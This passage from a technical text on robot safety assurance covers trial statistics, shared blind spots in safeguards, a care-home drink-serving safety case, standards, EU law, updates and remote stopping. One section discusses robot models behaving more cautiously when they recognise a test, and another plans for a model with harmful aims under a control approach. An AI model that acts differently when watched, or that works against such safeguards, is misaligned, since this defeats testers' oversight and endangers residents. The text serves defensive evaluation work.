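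The question must not come first in the same conversation, because it would remind the model to think about safety. As in the refusal test suggested earlier, each scene also needs a harmless version, or a robot that refuses everything would appear to have closed the gap. The knife trials in *LEASH* show why, because passing someone a knife is a normal kitchen task that a useful robot should be able to do safely. *LEASH* concludes that current models struggle to balance safety with collaboration.

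### Whether a robot model can recognise a test

A planner that behaves more carefully when it detects a test would make the results of every stage before real use too optimistic. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and a simulated kitchen contains many clues, such as unnaturally clean surfaces and slightly wrong shadows.

The evidence from robots doesn't yet support this concern. The closest result is in *LEASH*, where the models were more cautious on the real robot than in simulation, which is the opposite of what the concern predicts. They might have judged that nobody could be hurt in a simulation, or failed to recognise a simulated hand as a hand, or the real task might have been harder. *LEASH* doesn't claim that the models recognised a test.

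Staged hardware trials also contain clues that the danger isn't real. In RoboHarm, the supposed baby was a doll, and ČT24 describes the supposed power bank as a black cube that looked like one. A model that noticed this could reasonably conclude that the action was harmless. Astra's behaviour towards the doll therefore doesn't establish what it would do to a baby. It is still a bad sign, because a robot in a home might mistake a sleeping baby for a doll.

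A direct experiment would keep the hazard the same and change only the clues that it is a test. Half of the runs could be in a bare laboratory with tape on the floor, and half in a furnished kitchen with hidden cameras. The developer would need about 200 runs in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe acts from 10% to 20%. The planner's written reasoning might also mention a test, though a model could recognise one without writing it down. A difference in the VLA's movements alone would be weaker evidence, since unfamiliar images can change its behaviour even if it doesn't recognise a test.

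### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that a robot burns someone on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips with a hot pan. If 10,000 homes each had three such trips a day, that limit would still allow about three burns a day.

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

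$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs 30,000 clean trials. At two minutes each, these would take one robot 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days, not counting the time to refill the pan and reset the scene. By the same rule, the three models that never fired in 30 runs of a simulated scene could still fire in up to about 10% of runs of that scene.

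The developer can still support the claim after one failure, but needs about 47,000 trials in total, or about 63,000 after two failures. The developer has to choose the stopping rule in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the numbers look good will eventually get a good result by luck.

A robot's failure rate also needs to be well below the limit for the robot to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

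Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Thirty thousand trips across one kitchen say a lot about that kitchen and very little about the next one. For $m$ trials in each scene and a correlation $\rho$ between trials in the same scene, a total of $n$ trials is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In RoboHarm, Fable refused in all 20 trials of one scene and in none of the other 80, by Tom's Hardware's count, so $\rho$ for its refusals was 1. Its 100 trials were worth about five for predicting whether it would refuse in a new scene. Robocurve would have learned more about refusals from 100 different scenes with one trial each.

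### Ways to need fewer trials

The most useful shortcut is to test the dangerous situations directly. If a child comes within reach on 1 in 100 trips, most of the 30,000 trials would have no child nearby. A developer could instead stage the encounter with a moving dummy. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 10,000, the robot may fail in at most 1 in 100 encounters. Showing this takes 300 trials without a failure, or ten hours. The calculation assumes that the developer knows how often children come within reach. If they do so on 1 in 20 trips, the same result only shows that the overall rate is below 5 in 10,000. It also assumes that the dummy moves like a child and that the robot doesn't burn anyone in other ways.

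Developers can also test safety layers separately. Suppose 300 trials without a failure show that the VLA swings the pan too close at most 1 time in 100, and another 300 show that the filter misses at most 1 such swing in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 for both failing, after 600 trials, although the confidence that both limits hold may be only 90%. Multiplying is valid only if developers test the filter on the kind of dangerous swing that the VLA produces, in the conditions that cause it. If steam on a shared camera makes both fail together, testing the filter in a clear kitchen won't reveal the problem.

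Simulation can supply rare situations in large numbers. The developer makes hazards more common than they are in real life and then gives each failure a smaller weight:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{fail}_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{fail}_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, $P(x_i)$ is how often its scene occurs in real homes, and $Q(x_i)$ is how often it occurs in the simulator. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real trips is in near darkness, but 500 of 1,000 simulated runs are. Each failure in the dark then gets a weight of 0.002. If 100 of the dark runs fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 2 in 10,000. The estimate depends on knowing how often real trips are in the dark and on accurately simulating how darkness affects the camera, and extra simulated runs can't correct an error in either.

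Near misses provide information that a count of accidents leaves out. Measuring how close a robot comes to contact is good for finding a robot that is getting worse, but it is a poor basis for claiming that contact almost never happens. Suppose that in 100 trials, the pan's closest distance to the dummy averages 20 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. If the distances follow a bell curve, contact is four standard deviations from the average and should happen about once in 30,000 trips. But that estimate assumes the robot has detected the child and is steering around it. If the robot fails to detect the child once in 1,000 trips, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 trials includes such a failure.

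A developer can also reasonably count trials from an earlier version of the robot if only an unrelated part has changed. But further training of a VLA can change how the robot moves in any scene, so the old trials then count only as far as the developer can show that the relevant behaviour stayed the same. If updates are frequent, no version may be in use long enough to collect 30,000 trials. Keeping the safety filter and stopping system unchanged between updates helps, because evidence about those parts can remain valid while the VLA improves.

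### What supervised use adds

Supervised use can provide figures that testers otherwise have to assume, such as how often a child comes near the stove. It can also reveal hazards that no one thought to stage. The robot should start with tasks in which a failure does little damage, such as carrying a cold pan, because the supervisor often can't react in time to prevent a burn.

The supervisor's interventions make the safety record harder to interpret. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 trips, nobody gets burned, and the supervisor steps in 12 times. If all 12 interventions were unnecessary, the 95% upper confidence limit on the burn rate is 3 in 10,000. If each one prevented a burn, the robot would have caused 12 burns without the supervisor, and the limit is about 19 in 10,000. Developers should publish both figures. They can narrow the range by recreating each situation with a dummy in place of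 the person and letting the robot continue.

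## Building a safety case for a deployed robot

After testing a robot, a developer still has to convince someone, such as the manager of a care home, that it is safe enough to use. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail do this with a safety case. They state one main claim, break it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each, so a reviewer can challenge any step. Rachman and colleagues imagine care homes in 2036 where humanoids bring residents coffee. This is a demanding example because the drink can scald, the residents are frail, and the robot has to come close to them to be useful.

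### The main claim

Nobody can test a claim as vague as "the robot is safe". A testable claim specifies the robot, the task, the place and the acceptable risk:

> Robot A, running software version 4.2, carries lidded hot drinks from the kitchen to tables in the ground-floor lounge of one care home while a carer is present, and seriously injures someone on fewer than one in a million trips.

This doesn't cover soup, the upper floors, night shifts without staff, or version 4.3. If 40 residents have three drinks a day each, the robot makes 120 trips a day, and the limit allows one serious injury about every 23 years. Across 1,000 such homes, that is about 44 a year. The developer shouldn't set this limit alone, because the residents bear the risk. Injury rates for human carers would be a useful comparison, but few homes probably record spills per drink served.

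Testing the whole claim directly would take three million clean trips, or 68 years in one home, so the developer has to combine smaller results. Suppose tests show that the VLA tips or drops the cup on at most 1 in 1,000 trips, that the lid leaks in at most 1 in 100 of those cases, and that the drink is still hot enough to cause a serious burn in at most 1 in 100 of those leaks. Together, these results give at most 1 serious scald in 10 million trips, a tenth of the limit. The developer should divide the rest of the limit among the other known hazards, but leave some unallocated for hazards they haven't thought of.

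| Hazard | Safeguards | Evidence to ask for | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm tips or drops the cup | A locking lid, cooler drinks, a limit on acceleration | Spill tests with full cups, including emergency stops | The lid comes off when the robot grips the cup by it |
| The arm or base hits a resident | Speed and force limits in a separate safety controller | Forces on a dummy from the hand, elbow and base | A force above the limit, or any way for the model to change the limit |
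| A resident gets a drink that is unsafe for them | A planner rule, and a software check against care records | The rate of dangerous plans in scenes the reviewer chose | The robot serves ordinary tea to someone who needs thickened drinks |
| The cup ends up where someone will knock it over | A rule about where cups may stand, and a camera check | Staged trials on cluttered tables | The robot reports success with the cup on the table's edge |
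| The robot stops while holding a drink | A stopping procedure that puts the cup on a tray | Stops at random moments, including network and power failures | A fall, a dropped cup or a blocked exit |

The simplest safeguards come first because the European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risks that remain. Water at 60°C can burn skin badly within seconds, while at 50°C it takes minutes, so serving cooler coffee reduces the danger whatever the VLA does. Thickened drinks, for residents who can't swallow thin liquids safely, need a different kind of safeguard.

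### Which results can carry weight

A limit on contact force is among the strongest evidence a developer can offer. Suppose a part of the robot with effective mass $m$ hits someone at speed $v$, and the body compresses like a spring of stiffness $k$. If all the energy of motion goes into compressing it, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = v\sqrt{mk}.$$

A collision with a mass of 5 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre produces a peak force of 88 newtons at 0.25 metres per second and 354 newtons at 1 metre per second. A safety controller that caps the speed also caps this force, whatever the VLA outputs, and a reviewer can check the result with a dummy. If the arm pins someone against a wall, the force depends on the motors, so the controller also needs a torque limit. Frail residents need lower limits than healthy factory workers.

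A lower measured rate of dangerous plans can also support the safety case, but only for conditions like those in the test. The reviewer should ask for separate results with hazards missing from the planner's map, since missing hazards could triple the rate in the earlier RoboGuard example. Activation steering and safety training may explain a low rate, but the reviewer should give credit for the rate, not the method. Faster diagnosis after an incident is also useful because it can prevent repeat injuries, though not the first one.

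No method can yet prove that a model has no harmful aim. A probe for harmful aims would need labelled examples of robots that have them, and nobody has a reliable set. A model that behaves well in tests may also behave badly elsewhere. The safety case should therefore not depend on the model's aims being harmless. Following the control approach, the developer can assume that the VLA will issue the worst commands the safeguards allow, and work out what would happen. For example, a locking lid that the robot can't open would make it much harder to pour coffee over someone. Conventional software could also compare a tag on the cup with the resident's care record, which would stop many wrong drinks from being served even if the planner chose them deliberately.

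### Three safeguards with one blind spot

Multiplying small probabilities is the step most likely to be wrong in a safety case. In the spill calculation, for instance, a VLA that grips the cup by its lid may both drop the cup and open it, so the two failures aren't independent.

Suppose a plan check, a runtime monitor and a safety filter each miss 10% of hazards. As in the earlier example of three layers, they jointly miss only 1 in 1,000 if their misses are independent. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses have the same cause. All three use a camera on the robot's head, for example, and it can't see a resident who has fallen and is lying close to the base. If each safeguard misses a share $m$ of hazards, and a share $s$ falls in the common blind spot, all three miss

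$$P = s + (1-s)\left(\frac{m-s}{1-s}\right)^3.$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $s = 0.05$, this rate is 5.01%, about 50 times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently. Nearly all of it comes from the blind spot. The rate would stay at about 5% with a fourth safeguard that uses the same camera, or if all three safeguards were perfect outside the blind spot. A distance sensor near the floor that detects 90% of the people the camera misses would lower the rate to about 0.5%.

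### Looking for shared blind spots

A reviewer can start on paper by listing what each safeguard depends on: its sensors, its map, its training data, its power supply and the software that processes its inputs. Anything listed under two safeguards could cause both to fail. Two vision-language models may look independent on this list even though both learned from similar pictures, few of which showed people lying on the floor.

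The next step is to run every safeguard on the same hazards and count the hazards that more than one safeguard misses. The plan check would normally reject a dangerous plan before the monitor or the filter had anything to detect, so the developer should run these tests in simulation or with a dummy and have each safeguard record its decision without acting on it. Out of 1,000 hazards, two safeguards that each miss 10% would both miss about 10 if their misses were independent, but about 53 with the blind spot described above. Even 100 hazards would probably be enough to reveal a problem this large, since there would be only about a 0.6% chance that none of them was missed by all three safeguards.

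A test can reveal a blind spot that several safeguards share only if it includes the conditions that cause it. The safeguards' designers may overlook the same conditions when they write the tests, so carers should suggest scenes too. They know where residents fall, who sleeps under a blanket in a chair, and how dark the corridor gets in winter. The developer can also disturb one shared input at a time, by steaming up the camera or giving the robot an out-of-date map. If several safeguards fail at once, they aren't separate layers of protection against that hazard.

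### What the standards accept

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, excludes uses where the public or non-working adults have access, so it doesn't cover a robot in a care-home lounge (ISO, 2025). A developer can use its methods but can't offer compliance with it as proof that the robot is safe around residents.

The closest match is ISO 13482. Its new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial robots, including physical contact with people, but not medical applications. In June 2026, it was a final draft awaiting approval, and it will replace the 2014 edition.

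ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes ISO 25785-1, a standard for humanoids and other robots that need power to stay balanced. The standard was still a committee draft in June 2026 and covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For other settings, it refers developers to standards such as ISO 13482. A wheeled base that stays upright without power could avoid much of the difficulty, which is a good reason not to use a humanoid for this job.

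IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, covers electronic systems that people's safety depends on, such as an emergency stop, and grades them by safety integrity level. At level 2, a safety function that operates continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one robot. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of components with a strict development process that traces each requirement to a part of the design and to tests.

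Learned models fit this process badly. Nobody can trace the requirement "detect a person lying on the floor" to particular weights in a network. Duplicating the hardware helps when a part wears out, but not when the network misses a person, because a second chip running the same network will make the same mistake on the same image.

BSI, the British standards body, says existing functional safety standards don't fully address AI in safety-critical systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report on the problem, and a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the specification's requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The part with worked examples, which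 has the same title as the 2024 report, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

For now, the care-home robot should use conventional safety functions to guard against the AI's mistakes. A speed limit, a bumper and a stop circuit can go through the established process, on isolated hardware such as NVIDIA's Halos, while the VLA remains outside that process. This covers collisions well, but there is weaker evidence that the robot won't bring someone the wrong drink. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

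### Dates and duties in the European Union

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable and the law that sets the AI requirements for machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the Omnibus's entry-into-force date as 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as biometric identification |
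| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in several other kinds of product, and the deadline for equivalent requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

A care-home robot would normally count as machinery, so its maker will follow the Machinery Regulation instead of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission has yet to write the AI requirements it will add to that regulation. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but EUROGIP points out that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the requirements are added, the regulation's general safety requirements apply, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

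Some machines need an outside assessment before sale. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of them, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. That phrase isn't in the regulation's list of definitions, so it's debatable whether the category includes a network whose weights stay fixed after release. A learned person detector that triggers the emergency stop performs a safety function, but a VLA controlling a robot that carries coffee normally doesn't, because its purpose is to get the coffee delivered.

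The Omnibus defines safety components under the AI Act more broadly. It leaves out AI used only for automation or convenience, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, which seems to describe the VLA. However, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment. A developer who uses only conventional safety functions may avoid both the assessment and the new AI requirements. This encourages independent safeguards, which is good, but it could leave the planner's and VLA's decisions without outside review. A care home should ask for such a review even if the law doesn't require one.

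### Updates that invalidate evidence

A safety case applies to a specific version of the robot, and developers will want to release new versions. They should record in advance which evidence each kind of change invalidates.

| Change | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|
| New VLA weights | Spill and placement tests, monitor thresholds, probes |
| New planner or new written rules | The rate of dangerous plans, refusals and requests for help |
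| New safety controller software | Contact forces, stops and every test that relied on them |
| New cups or lids | Grip and spill tests |
| New floor plan or lighting | Maps, person detection and shared blind spots |

If only the VLA changes, the contact-force tests remain valid. A planner that runs in the cloud is harder to manage, because its provider could change it while the robot stays the same. The developer should require the provider to fix the planner's version and give notice before changing it.

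The law requires a new assessment for fewer changes than the safety case does. The European Union defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The modification must also require either new guards and changes to the safety control system, or extra protection for stability or strength. A planned VLA update that doubles the rate of spills would probably not qualify, although it would invalidate the spill calculation.

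### One fault in a thousand robots

Robots with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, while mistakes vary from one human carer to another. If a supplier sends every home a new cup that the VLA grips badly, every robot may start spilling drinks on the same morning. Fleets may soon be large enough for this to matter. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

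Releasing an update to a few robots first limits the damage if the update is faulty. Ten robots making 120 trips a day each complete 6,000 trips in five days. If the update causes a spill on 1 in 2,000 trips, there is a 95% chance of at least one spill, and about three on average. A fleet of 1,000 robots would average 60 a day. But if the fault causes a spill on only 1 in 100,000 trips, the ten robots have a 6% chance of revealing it, and the full fleet would average more than one spill a day. The trial should also include different buildings, cups and residents, or the conditions that cause the fault may not occur in it.

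### Logs that allow a diagnosis

At 1.2 spills a day, finding the cause in two days instead of two weeks would prevent about 14 spills. The speed of diagnosis depends largely on what the robot recorded. A useful log contains the camera images, joint readings, instruction, planner text, commanded movements, software versions, and every intervention by the monitor, filter or safety controller.

For a VLA such as π0, the log should also contain the random noise from which the action expert generated each chunk, because the same images may produce a different movement if the noise changes. With the logged noise and an archived copy of the weights, the developer can recompute the activations and use probes and patching to find out whether the model missed the resident or detected them and moved anyway. The robot then doesn't need to store the activations, which would take up far more space.

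The robot's own log can't show what its sensors missed. A fixed camera or a carer's account may be the only evidence that someone was lying beside the robot's base. But continuous video of residents is a serious intrusion. The robot could overwrite its recordings after a few minutes unless a safeguard intervenes or a carer presses a button. Recordings of near misses that prompt neither would be lost, so the home has to decide how much of the residents' privacy to give up to keep them.

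### Reaching robots that are offline

A developer that finds a dangerous fault has to stop the affected robots. A robot whose VLA runs in the cloud can't get new movements without a connection, although it still needs a safe way to finish its current one. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) describes a model that runs entirely on local hardware. A robot with this kind of model can keep working when the network fails, but a message to stop may not reach it.

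One solution is for the safety controller, not the VLA, to require a signed renewal of the robot's permission to operate every 24 hours. Without a renewal, the robot would finish or abandon its delivery, put the cup down and park. A robot that lost its connection could then use a faulty version for at most a day, or about 120 trips. Shortening the period to an hour would cut this to about five trips if the trips were spread evenly, but a network failure lasting more than an hour would then stop the drinks service. With either period, the home needs enough carers to take over, and they should be able to stop the robot by hand without waiting for the developer.
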